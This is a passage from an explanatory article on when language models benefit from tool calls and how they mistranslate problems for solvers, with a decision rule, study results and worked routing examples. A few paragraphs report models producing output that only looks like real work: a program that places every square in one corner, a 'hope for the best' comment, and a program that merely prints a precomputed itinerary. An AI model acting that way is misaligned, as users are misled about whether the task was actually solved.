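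How much a tool call helps depends heavily on how much calculation the problem needs. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the first terms of a hidden logical formula, along with 32 examples of its inputs and outputs, and asked for the next term. The prompt always contains enough information to find it, but each known term adds to the calculation. With 15 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next one in 10 out of 10 cases without running code, so code would have added cost without improving accuracy. With 127 known terms, it succeeded in 3 out of 100 cases without code and 50 out of 50 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 3 out of 100 without code and 49 out of 50 with it.

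Weaker models may also need more calls to get the same benefit. At 127 terms, a single call was often enough for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, while the 4-billion version needed several rounds of running and revising its code. Most models also needed several rounds in *MathConstraint*, so an answer can require far more resources than a single call.

### A rule for deciding

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on what a right answer is worth and how much harm a wrong one does. Let p be the chance that the final answer is right, V the value of a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Then:

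expected value = pV − (1 − p)L − cost

If a right answer gains V = 1 and a wrong answer loses L = 4, a model that is right 80% of the time unaided gives answers worth an average of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 4 = 0. If a tool raises its accuracy, p, to 0.90 at an extra cost of 0.05, the average rises to 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the model should call the tool.

Subtracting one value from the other gives a shorter test. If the tool raises p by Δp and adds a cost of c, the call pays when

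Δp · (V + L) > c

Each error the tool removes is worth V + L, because the user gains a right answer and avoids the loss from a wrong one. In the example, V + L is 5, so the call is worth making if it raises p by more than 0.05 / 5, or one percentage point.

The same rule can favour text. The cases below all use V = 1 and an extra cost of 0.05 for the tool.

| Case | p in text | p with tool | L | Value of text | Value of tool |
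|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Easy question | 0.99 | 0.995 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Small gain, costly mistakes | 0.80 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Small gain, harmless mistakes | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Tool that misleads the model | 0.80 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

On the easy question, the tool can barely improve accuracy. A four-point gain justifies a call when mistakes have serious consequences, but not when they are harmless. A tool that lowers accuracy isn't worth calling, even if the call is free.

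A tool call can also take less compute than working in text. On the network of 10,000 junctions, it would take far less than generating 300,000 tokens of text, and it would be more accurate.

Sometimes the best choice is to decline to answer. If declining has a value of 0, answering is better only when p is above L / (V + L), which is 0.80 in the example. The unaided model's p is exactly 0.80, so on average its answers are worth no more than declining.

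The formula counts every answer that isn't right as wrong, so it undervalues tools that report an error when they fail. Suppose a tool leads to a right answer 80% of the time, a wrong answer 2% of the time, and a reported error the remaining 18%. If the system passes those errors on to the user, its value is 0.80 − 0.02 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.67, which is higher than the 0.45 above even though the user gets fewer right answers.

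To apply the rule, a system has to guess p for the current question, both with and without the tool, because neither value is available in advance.

### Unnecessary calls and missed calls

Wu and colleagues measured how good these guesses are. They ran seven models on the same questions without a tool, with a compulsory call, and with the model free to decide. The difference between the first two scores shows how much a call helped or hurt on each question. The gain can't exceed the room for improvement, so a call can't help a model that already answers perfectly but can still hurt it. The table shows some of their results, with scores from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often the model called the tool when it was free to decide.

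| Task | Model | Never calls | Always calls | Free to decide | Calls made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying several numbers | GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Squaring long numbers | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 56% |
| Word problems with large numbers | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Word problems with large numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 97% |
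| Short factual questions | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% |

The first four rows use a calculator and the last uses web search. When GPT-5.5 multiplied several numbers, it called the calculator on 66% of problems, though a call could have improved its answer on only about 1%. That 1% is only known afterwards, so the calls were not necessarily wasteful. With L = 4 and a cost of 0.05 per call, a gain of one percentage point just breaks even, so calling every time would be reasonable if the penalty for mistakes were any higher.

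Mistral Small 3.1, by contrast, used the calculator too rarely. It could not square long numbers without the calculator, yet it skipped the calculator on 44% of them and lost about half the accuracy it would have had by always using the tool.

On the factual questions, GPT-5.5 searched about half the time and scored only 0.01 higher than if it had never searched. Someone who knew every outcome in advance would have searched on 11% of the questions and scored 0.76. Wu and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, which leaves little room for written arithmetic or for using long search results, so the cap could have lowered scores both with and without tools.

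Some tool calls made good answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B gave 150 highly accurate answers about named things without searching, and 48 of them got worse when it had to search. Of its other 350 answers, 154 improved. In one case, the user asked about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the model wrote about football instead, with several errors.

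*ToolGate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It recorded which answer the model favoured just before and just after each tool call. Only 11.8% of calls changed a wrong answer to a right one, while 9.9% did the reverse. The other 78% had no immediate effect on whether the answer was right, although some may have supplied information that helped later.

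Which mistake is more common depends on the model and the subject. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool call as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong and unnecessary otherwise. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all questions.

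| Model | Unnecessary calls, arithmetic | Missed calls, arithmetic | Unnecessary calls, factual | Missed calls, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B skipped the calculator on about three quarters of the arithmetic problems it could not reliably solve alone. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on about 45% of the problems it could reliably solve without it. On factual questions, however, Qwen3-8B skipped necessary tool calls more often than it made unnecessary ones, so a fixed correction such as "call less often" would help it with arithmetic but hurt it on factual questions.

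The standard of ten right answers out of ten is strict, so some of the missed calls are on problems that a model gets right nine times out of ten. But the strictness makes sense when a mistake costs much more than a call. In the worked example, raising p from 0.90 to nearly 1 is worth about 0.50, ten times the cost of the call.

Even a tool that the model rarely calls can lower accuracy. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) asked six models questions that they could answer from their own knowledge, with and without access to a tool they didn't need. With the tool available, the share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A developer who adds a tool for a few hard questions may therefore make the model less accurate on the easy ones.

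### Can instructions or training improve the choice?

An early study of this problem, *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024), compared ways of getting six models to use code or text on 14 tasks, all of which code can solve. No method was best on every task, and telling a model to always write code sometimes lowered its accuracy.

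GPT-4o, which could choose whether to run code, multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. It made its errors on mid-sized numbers, which were too long to multiply reliably in text, but for which it often didn't use code. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini switched to code with shorter numbers and got every multiplication right. GPT-4o's greater skill in text seems to have made it less reliable here, because it kept working in text when the numbers were long enough to need code.

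Using code doesn't help a model find an answer if the program only evaluates a guess. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues also asked models to make 24 from four numbers. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the possible combinations. GPT-4o mini guessed an answer in text and used code only to evaluate it. One of its guesses was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25. Counting tool calls is therefore a poor measure of how much of a problem a model delegates.

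The models in that study are now old, but newer tests show that instructions still control tool use only crudely. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task with easy, medium and hard versions. By default, models called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking models to use tools only if necessary had almost no effect.

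A stronger instruction, that tools are expensive and the model should use them sparingly, reduced calls, but often ones the model needed. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Llama 3.3 70B, however, made fewer calls with almost no loss of accuracy. But when Sun and colleagues told it to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. It wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

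Sun and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a task needed a tool from each model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally before it writes its first token. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They then used its prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

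Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the method works, because the hard tasks have obvious features, such as trillion-scale numbers and invented names, that the classifier may have learned to spot. Cheng and colleagues defined need by each model's own record and found a similar signal, which was fairly clear for arithmetic and weaker for factual questions. They found that in most of the wrong decisions, the internal signal was right but the model didn't act on it.

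A tool call may not help even when the model needs help. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict when a model needs help. On the questions about named things, letting the classifier decide when to call the tool raised Mistral Small 3.1's score from 0.70 to 0.79. On word problems with large numbers, it lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.43. Mistral needed help with those problems, but it used the calculator so badly that more calls led to more errors. Wu and colleagues were much less successful at predicting whether a call would improve the answer than at predicting need, because improvement depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

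Another option is to train the model itself. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to mix text and code on 107 reasoning and planning tasks, then tested them on 37 others. Their best model, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 44.1% to 72.4%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-4o with code and 58.6% for GPT-4o with text alone. The training taught the model both when to write programs and how to write better ones, so the gain can't be attributed to better choices alone.

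During part of the training, each attempt earned 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 0.1 if it took more than six turns. Response format could add or subtract another 0.1. In the rule above, this means V = 1, L = 0 and almost no penalty for the first few calls. This scoring gives the model no reason to withhold an answer when it is unsure, and the model may need different training for work where mistakes do serious harm.

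The model also faces little time pressure. The system allowed up to eight calls of up to 60 seconds each. In one recorded run, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first program searched inefficiently and ran out of time. The model then wrote a faster program, which found a solution, and a third to check the moves. The answer was right, but the user would have waited more than a minute for the first program, which returned nothing.

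### A correct answer to a different question

A model can be right to call a tool and still pick the wrong one. In the earlier example of six one-way roads from A to E, suppose roadworks end and the road from C to D now takes 5 minutes instead of 8. A driver asks for the quickest route from A to E that visits every stop.

This is a touring problem, because the route has to include B, C and D. If the model calls shortest_path with A as the start and E as the goal, the tool returns A-C-D-E, at 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 minutes. That is the quickest route from A to E, but it skips B. The correct answer is A-C-B-D-E, at 11 minutes.

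The call itself is sound, because the roads and times are accurate, the inputs match the declared format and the algorithm works as intended. The wrong route even looks better than the right one because it is a minute shorter. Before the roadworks ended, the quickest route happened to pass through every stop, so the same mistake would have produced the correct answer. A developer who tested the system on the original network would not have noticed the mistake.

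The two problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Dijkstra's algorithm easily finds the shortest route in a network with thousands of junctions. A tour with a fixed start and finish and 10 stops in between has over 3.6 million possible orders, and one with 20 stops has more than two quintillion. Touring solvers don't try every order, but the problem is still NP-hard. A system that compares tools only by cost and delay would therefore choose the shortest-path tool, which solves the wrong problem.

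In the decision rule, p has to account for this kind of mistake. If the model picks an unsuitable tool for one request in ten and nothing corrects the result, p can't be higher than 0.90, even if the solver never fails.

The risk is greater when the developer has supplied shortest_path and nothing for tours. The model should then write its own program, work in text or tell the driver that it has no suitable tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when no available tool fit the request, leading models still called one in 19.8% of cases, and open models did so in up to 37.5%. The tools in those tests were irrelevant to the request. A shortest-path tool is closely related to a touring problem, so it may be even harder for a model to reject.

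## What goes wrong when a problem is translated for the solver?

A model can choose the right tool and still describe the problem wrongly. Suppose the six roads keep their original times, but the one-minute street between B and C now runs only from B to C. Three routes lead from A to E. A-B-D-E takes 12 minutes, A-C-D-E takes 13 and A-B-C-D-E takes 16, so the right answer is A-B-D-E.

Now suppose the model swaps two letters in the tool call. It enters the street as ["C","B",1] instead of ["B","C",1], and the tool returns this payload:

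```json
{"route": ["A","C","B","D","E"], "minutes": 11}
```

Following this route means driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The payload is identical to the one in the original example, where the route was legal and correct. The algorithm worked properly on the network it received, and strict mode would accept either version of the entry.

### Errors that crash and errors that pass silently

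The table shows six ways to get this formalisation wrong. Each row starts from the correct network, with the street running from B to C, and adds one mistake.

| Error | What the model does | Solver's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Leaves out the user's remark that the van is too tall for the road from B to D | A-B-D-E, 12 minutes | A-C-D-E, 13 minutes |
| Wrong direction | Enters the street from B to C as C to B | A-C-B-D-E, 11 minutes | A-B-D-E, 12 minutes |
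| Wrong unit | Enters 240 for the road from A to B, which the user gave as 240 seconds | A-C-D-E, 13 minutes | A-B-D-E, 12 minutes |
| Wrong objective | Asks for the slowest route instead of the quickest | A-B-C-D-E, 16 minutes | A-B-D-E, 12 minutes |
| Unstated assumption | Treats every street as two-way | A-C-B-D-E, 11 minutes | A-B-D-E, 12 minutes |
| Misread number | Enters 3 instead of 8 for the road from C to D | A-C-D-E, 8 minutes | A-B-D-E, 12 minutes |

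All six mistakes produce a route and no error message. (The wrong objective needs a solver that accepts one, such as the optimisation solver in the declarative example, because shortest_path can only minimise.)

Other mistakes stop the run. If the model misspells the tool's name, writes "five" where a number belongs, or gives a goal that is not in the network, the software can report an error. If the model leaves out the road from D to E, the tool finds no route and can report that.

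For optimisation programs, *SemOPT* (2026) calls silent errors semantic and signalled errors syntactic. It counts cases where the solver finds no solution as syntactic. *PDDLCoder* (2026), a system that writes planning problems, separates formalisations with syntax errors from valid ones that have no solution, because the two need different repairs.

However, a "no solution" result signals a translation error only when the user knows that a solution exists. About 31% of the problems in *MathConstraint* have no solution, so a model that wrongly adds a constraint to a solvable problem can get a "no solution" result that looks like a proper answer.

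A program can run and still solve the wrong problem, and the mistake is often elementary. *MM-OptBench* (2026), a test of optimisation modelling from text and images, gives examples such as forgetting a capacity limit, optimising in the wrong direction and letting a yes-or-no decision take a fractional value. It also lists errors that stop a program, including malformed Python and missing libraries.

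*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic about planning problems. It argues that a planner reliably exposes missing objects and incomplete starting facts, because these mistakes can make a problem invalid or unsolvable. But the planner exposes them only when they do. If a model leaves out the road from A to B, for example, the solver can still find a route, so it returns A-C-D-E and reports no error.

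### Why a missing constraint makes an answer look better

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes translation errors by comparing two sets. F_user is the set of answers that meet the user's requirements, and F_model is the set that the formalisation allows. In the reversed-street example, F_user contains A-B-D-E, A-C-D-E and A-B-C-D-E, while F_model has A-C-B-D-E in place of A-B-C-D-E. The solver returns A-C-B-D-E because it is the quickest route in F_model.

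When a model leaves out a constraint, F_model contains everything in F_user and usually more. The lowest cost in a larger set can't be higher than the lowest cost in a smaller one:

min cost over F_model ≤ min cost over F_user

A missing constraint therefore never makes the reported optimal value worse, and it often makes it better. The driver of the tall van gets an estimate of 12 minutes, but the best legal route takes 13. A user who compares two formalisations and keeps the answer with the better value may be choosing the one with the missing constraint.

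An unnecessary constraint instead shrinks F_model, so the solver may miss the best answer. The solver reports a failure only if F_model is empty or time runs out.

A missing constraint can also go unnoticed because it doesn't change the answer for the data at hand. If a declarative model of the corrected road network leaves out only the constraint on entering and leaving B, the solver still returns the right 12-minute route. If the model also leaves out the constraint for C, the solver returns 10 minutes for the roads A-C, B-D and D-E, which don't form a connected route.

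The translation often has two steps, from words to mathematics and from mathematics to code, and either can go wrong. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for such errors, has a separate category for code that departs from a correct mathematical model, for example by maximising where the model minimises. *ORSMT* (2026) compares written mathematical models with their accompanying programs. Among 1,905 outputs that failed this comparison, 1,114 programs allowed decisions that the mathematics ruled out, and 1,232 ruled out decisions that the mathematics allowed, so at least 441 did both. Only 203 programs ranked decisions differently from the mathematics.

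### Three ways to write the same solver

Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often translation errors occur, using CP-SynC-XL, a test they published in May 2026. It contains 100 problems in areas such as scheduling, packing and routing. Of these, 58 ask for any answer that meets the constraints and 42 ask for the best one. Each problem has many sets of data, called instances, with 4,577 in total.

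The test used GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each problem, a model wrote one program, which then had to solve every instance within 256 seconds. The models wrote these programs in three ways:

- In plain Python, the model wrote the whole search itself, using only the standard library.
- With OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library, the model stated the variables and constraints in Python and left the search to a solver named CP-SAT.
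- In MiniZinc, a language made for stating constraints, the model wrote a declarative model, which also went to CP-SAT.

Before the main test, each program had to run on a small instance and then finish a harder one within 30 seconds. If it failed, the model could revise it up to four times. These trial runs checked whether the program produced output in the right format, but not whether the answer was correct.

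Wang, Song and colleagues dropped the instances that their reference solver could not solve in time, which left 2,565. The table shows the share of instances solved correctly, with fidelity in brackets.

| Way of writing the solver | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% (81.2%) | 60.6% (85.6%) | 29.1% (60.9%) |
| Python with OR-Tools | 70.2% (89.3%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 43.9% (83.9%) |
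| MiniZinc | 52.2% (92.4%) | 54.4% (92.5%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |

OR-Tools solved the most instances with every model, while MiniZinc had the highest fidelity. Since both used the same solver, the difference must come from how the models wrote the problem. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that the models are better at writing Python than MiniZinc. They attribute MiniZinc's fidelity to the checks its software runs on the written problem before solving it, which turn some mistakes into error messages.

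MiniZinc may also look more faithful because it answered fewer instances, and the ones it answered may have been easier.

### Answering more often or being right more often

Which method is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. GPT-5.3-Codex gave a wrong answer on 14.7% of all instances with plain Python, 8.4% with OR-Tools and 4.3% with MiniZinc. But with MiniZinc it left 43.5% unanswered, about twice as many as with OR-Tools.

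The earlier decision rule can weigh these outcomes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one loses L and no answer is worth 0. Ignoring the cost of running the programs, the average value per instance is:

| Way of writing the solver | L = 0 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 0.63 | 0.05 | −0.84 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 0.70 | 0.37 | −0.14 |
| MiniZinc | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

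MiniZinc becomes a better choice than OR-Tools when a wrong answer does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. OR-Tools is clearly better for a puzzle app. MiniZinc fails more often, but usually in a way that the system can report, so it may be better for a hospital rota that nobody will check.

The paper's figures are not fully consistent, though. An appendix puts the share of wrong answers among GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc results at 12.5%, while the main results imply 7.6%. Another appendix lists more than twice as many wrong answers for DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools as the main results imply. MiniZinc's lead over OR-Tools in fidelity is therefore uncertain. Both still do better than plain Python on fidelity for GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, even with the less favourable figures.

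### What the wrong programs had in common

Wang, Song and colleagues also read the OR-Tools programs to find out why they failed. They looked at the 12 problems with the most answers that broke a requirement, which accounted for 750 of the 837 such answers. In every case, they traced the failure to the translation, not the solver.

Omitted constraints caused 38% of these wrong answers. The descriptions list 4 to 10 constraints, often spread over several paragraphs, and the models sometimes skipped one or two. CP-SAT then found the best answer to the incomplete problem and reported it as optimal. Letting the model revise its program doesn't help with this mistake, because nothing in the run indicates that a constraint is missing.

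Another 36% came from mismatches in how the answer was written down. In one problem, about kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors trade donors with each other. All three models recorded a patient who received no kidney as matched to themselves, and the checker rejected this. A person might have understood the output, so the test may understate how often the answers were useful. But a program that takes the output as input could fail on it.

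Confusing a problem with a more famous one accounted for 16%. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer must collect a list of goods as cheaply as possible and can skip cities. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a visit to every city, as in the travelling salesman problem.

The remaining 10% came from misreading special values in the data. In a problem about a route with limited fuel, 0 meant that a move was free, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that treated every move marked 0 as impossible.

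Plain Python programs had the same translation errors, along with mistakes in the search itself. One problem is to fit small squares into a large one without overlap. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that placed every small square in the same corner if there were more than 34 of them or if the search took too many steps. The output was correctly formatted but useless as an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 added the comment "hope for the best" to similar code for a chess problem.

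Wang, Song and colleagues roughly estimate that mistakes like these caused 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 29% of Gemini's. Using a solver removes most of these mistakes because the model no longer writes the search, but the translation errors remain.

### How asking for speed introduces errors

A faithful formalisation can still be too slow to use. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by 11 models with expert versions of the same 561 optimisation tasks. For every model, most of the programs that reached the right value took longer to solve than the expert's. In one case, GPT-5.5's version needed about 236 times as much solver time. Most of the unanswered instances in CP-SynC-XL were also timeouts, so asking the model for a faster program seems natural.

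Wang, Song and colleagues tested this with a second prompt that asked for techniques such as tighter bounds and stronger pruning. DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% correct to 36.5%, and its fidelity fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. It returned slightly more answers, but far more of them were wrong. The two stronger models changed by at most 3.6 points.

The speed gains were also small. The median speed-up was only 1.03 to 1.12 times, and many instances ran more slowly.

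A bound speeds up a search by ruling out answers in advance, which is safe only if none of them could be the best. In the corrected road network, a model might add the rule that the route must leave A by the quickest road. The solver would then have less to search, but it would return A-C-D-E at 13 minutes and miss the 12-minute route. It would still report the result as optimal, because A-C-D-E is the best route that obeys the added rule.

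GPT-5.3-Codex made this kind of mistake in a problem about printing several designs with as few pressings as possible. It limited the number of extra copies of any one design without proving that the best plan would always stay within the limit. The limit ruled out the best plan in some instances, and accuracy on that problem fell from 100% to 43%.

In plain Python, the risk is an incomplete search, which checks only some of the possible answers. For the anti-magic square, a number puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex's original program tried every arrangement on small boards and used random swaps on larger ones. A faster version dropped the exhaustive search and aimed most swaps at cells that seemed to cause trouble. It could get stuck near a poor arrangement, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

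A model can also replace the objective with a guess. In a bus-driver scheduling problem, the data included a lower limit on the number of shifts any schedule could have. GPT-5.3-Codex treated this limit as the best known value and asked the solver for a schedule with exactly that many shifts. On most instances no such schedule exists, and accuracy fell from 75% to 8.3%.

Some shortcuts worked, however. GPT-5.3-Codex used a known rule of thumb to find a tour in which a knight visits every square of a chessboard and returns to its start, then passed the tour to the solver. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 56.7%. The shortcut was safe because any tour the rule found was a valid answer.

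Across all problems where the programs showed signs of unproved bounds, accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and fell by 6.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute this difference to the quality of the bounds, which were usually true for GPT-5.3-Codex. They found these programs by searching for patterns in the code, so the averages don't prove that the bounds caused every change.

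### When the data is in the text

CP-SynC-XL doesn't test whether models copy numbers correctly from a description, a common source of error, because each program received its data in a structured file. In *Large Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2026) tested problems where the data is part of the text. They gave six models 100 problems each in calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. The models answered directly, wrote a Python program or wrote code for the Z3 solver. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

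Formalising problems for a solver was about as accurate overall as answering directly. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models Amonkar and colleagues examined most closely, it was less accurate on trip planning and more accurate on meeting planning. Accuracy fell with both methods as problems gained constraints, but it usually fell later and more gradually when the models formalised the problem.

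Revision removed most crashes and most cases where the program found no plan. It had no effect on wrong plans, because a program that returns a plan never triggers a revision.

Amonkar and colleagues read 80 faulty programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 to see what caused the remaining errors. Of Qwen3's programs, 95% contained a wrongly defined constraint, while missing constraints and faulty search were much less common. Many of the mistakes were simple misreadings, such as mistaking a start time for an end time. In CP-SynC-XL, however, missing constraints were the most common error. The difference may come from the tasks, since models that read the data from the text have many more chances to get a detail wrong.

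Some programs did not solve anything. In one trip-planning case, DeepSeek-R1 worked out an itinerary in its reasoning, then wrote a program that only printed it. The program contained no constraints or search, but from the outside it looks like a successful tool call. Amonkar and colleagues also read 160 records of the reasoning that preceded the code. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's records and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's stuck to formalising the problem. In the rest, the model tried to solve the problem itself, even when it then wrote a proper program.

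### Longer arguments and distracting facts

Logic puzzles let researchers vary the difficulty of a translation step by step. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke compared models that reasoned in text with models that translated the puzzle into logic for a solver, allowing each method only one attempt (*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, *Neurosymbolic AI*, 2026).

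On three standard puzzle sets, the solver made almost no difference. The average change for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5 ranged from −0.25 to +0.63 points. Pan and colleagues reported gains of about 12 points on two of these sets with GPT-4 in 2023, but newer models solve nearly all of the puzzles in text.

The solver helped more on new puzzles that required longer chains of reasoning. It was about as accurate as reasoning in text on puzzles of up to five steps, and about 14 points more accurate on those of 14 to 17 steps. The solver kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on puzzles of one or two steps, while reasoning in text kept 62.2%.

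Irrelevant facts and rules also reduced accuracy less when a solver did the reasoning. On puzzles of six to nine steps, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke raised the chance of adding valid but irrelevant rules and facts from 20% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% when the model reasoned in text and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. Adding copies of facts with different names had little effect on either method.

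The model has to translate every rule, including irrelevant ones that the solver can ignore. With the solver, accuracy fell from 90.9% on the puzzles with the fewest rules to 75.7% on those with the most. The solver's reasoning doesn't get worse as puzzles get longer, so this drop mostly reflects translation errors. For example, a model may use two names for the same property, and the solver then can't connect the facts that mention it. When the model reasoned in text instead, accuracy fell more, from 89.0% to 65.1%.

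The type of error also changed with model size. Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters often produced formulas that the solver could not parse. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters failed less often and mostly produced valid formulas. Their remaining errors were usually formulas that did not match the meaning of the problem, which are harder to notice.

In these tests, when the solver rejected an unreadable formula, the system picked one of the possible answers at random, so the failure could go unnoticed. With three options, the guess would be right a third of the time.

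### Silent errors in optimisation and planning

Recent work on optimisation shows that translations can run far more often than they are correct. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) attributes only 21% to 31% of failures to coding errors that a solver's error messages can help fix. It also reports that, in a test of problems that combine several parts, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced optimisation models that the solver could solve 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% were correct.

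The same model had a fidelity of 83.9% with OR-Tools in CP-SynC-XL. The two tests may define correctness differently, but the contrast suggests that fidelity depends heavily on the task. A developer therefore can't apply a figure from one set of problems to another.

In planning, a language model typically translates a task into PDDL, a language that describes the objects, starting facts, possible actions and goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste (2026) tested this on 2,550 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing planetary rovers. The actions were already defined, so the models only had to describe each problem.

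When the models wrote each problem description all at once, Qwen 3.5 got 7.06% of the descriptions wrong and GPT-OSS-120B got 5.53% wrong. Saraiva and Kirste then gave the models tools for adding objects, facts and goals. Planning software checked each addition and rejected invalid ones, such as a fact about an object that did not exist. The error rates fell to 0.24% and 0.59%, or 6 and 15 problems.

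Most of the remaining errors involved extra or missing starting facts. The software can't reject a false fact if it is well formed and consistent with the rest of the description. These errors did not always make the plan invalid. Qwen's 6 wrong descriptions led to only 2 invalid plans, while GPT-OSS-120B's 15 led to 12.

These problems are much easier to translate than most real requests. Their descriptions came from templates, and Saraiva and Kirste note that they did not test vague or incomplete instructions from real users.

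### Do newer models and familiar interfaces solve the problem?

Most of these errors may disappear as models improve and as developers let them use languages they handle well, and there is some evidence for this. Saraiva and Kirste cite two studies of block-stacking problems. In the earlier one, GPT-4o's descriptions of the problems led to valid plans in 65.5% of cases. In the other, from 2026, Gemini 3 Flash described all 200 problems correctly. The improvement is large, though the problem sets differ.

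On harder problems, the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models make fewer silent errors. In the main results of CP-SynC-XL, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more instances with OR-Tools than the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, mainly because they answered instances that it left unanswered. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 were both wrong on 8.4% of all instances, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 10.0%. However, the appendix lists DeepSeek-V3.2's share of wrong answers as 18.3%, which would mean that the stronger models made far fewer silent errors.

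Even strong models get constraints wrong. *FrontierOR* (2026), a test of large optimisation problems, sorted several models' errors by type. Wrongly specified constraints were the most common type for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its errors. Programming mistakes were the most common for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 34.6%, and the newer Claude Fable 5, at 32.0%. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show which model made fewer errors overall.

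A familiar interface helps mainly because the model produces more answers with it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 18 percentage points more of the instances with OR-Tools than with MiniZinc, but it also gave about twice as many wrong answers. In the planning study, the interface removed most of the errors, probably because software checked each entry as the model made it.

Better models also can't recover information that the user never gave. All three models made the same mistake in the kidney exchange problem because the description did not say how to record an unmatched patient. If a driver says only that a one-minute street connects B and C, the model has to guess or ask which way the traffic runs.

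## What does a model do when a tool fails or returns a wrong result?

Even a correct formalisation is no use if the tool that receives it fails. In the original road example, the quickest route from A to E runs through C, B and D and takes 11 minutes. Suppose the model sends shortest_path the right roads and gets back one of these three payloads:

```json
{"status": "error", "message": "timed out after 30 seconds"}

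{"status": "ok", "route": null, "minutes": null}

{"status": "ok", "route": ["A","B","D","E"], "minutes": 12}
```

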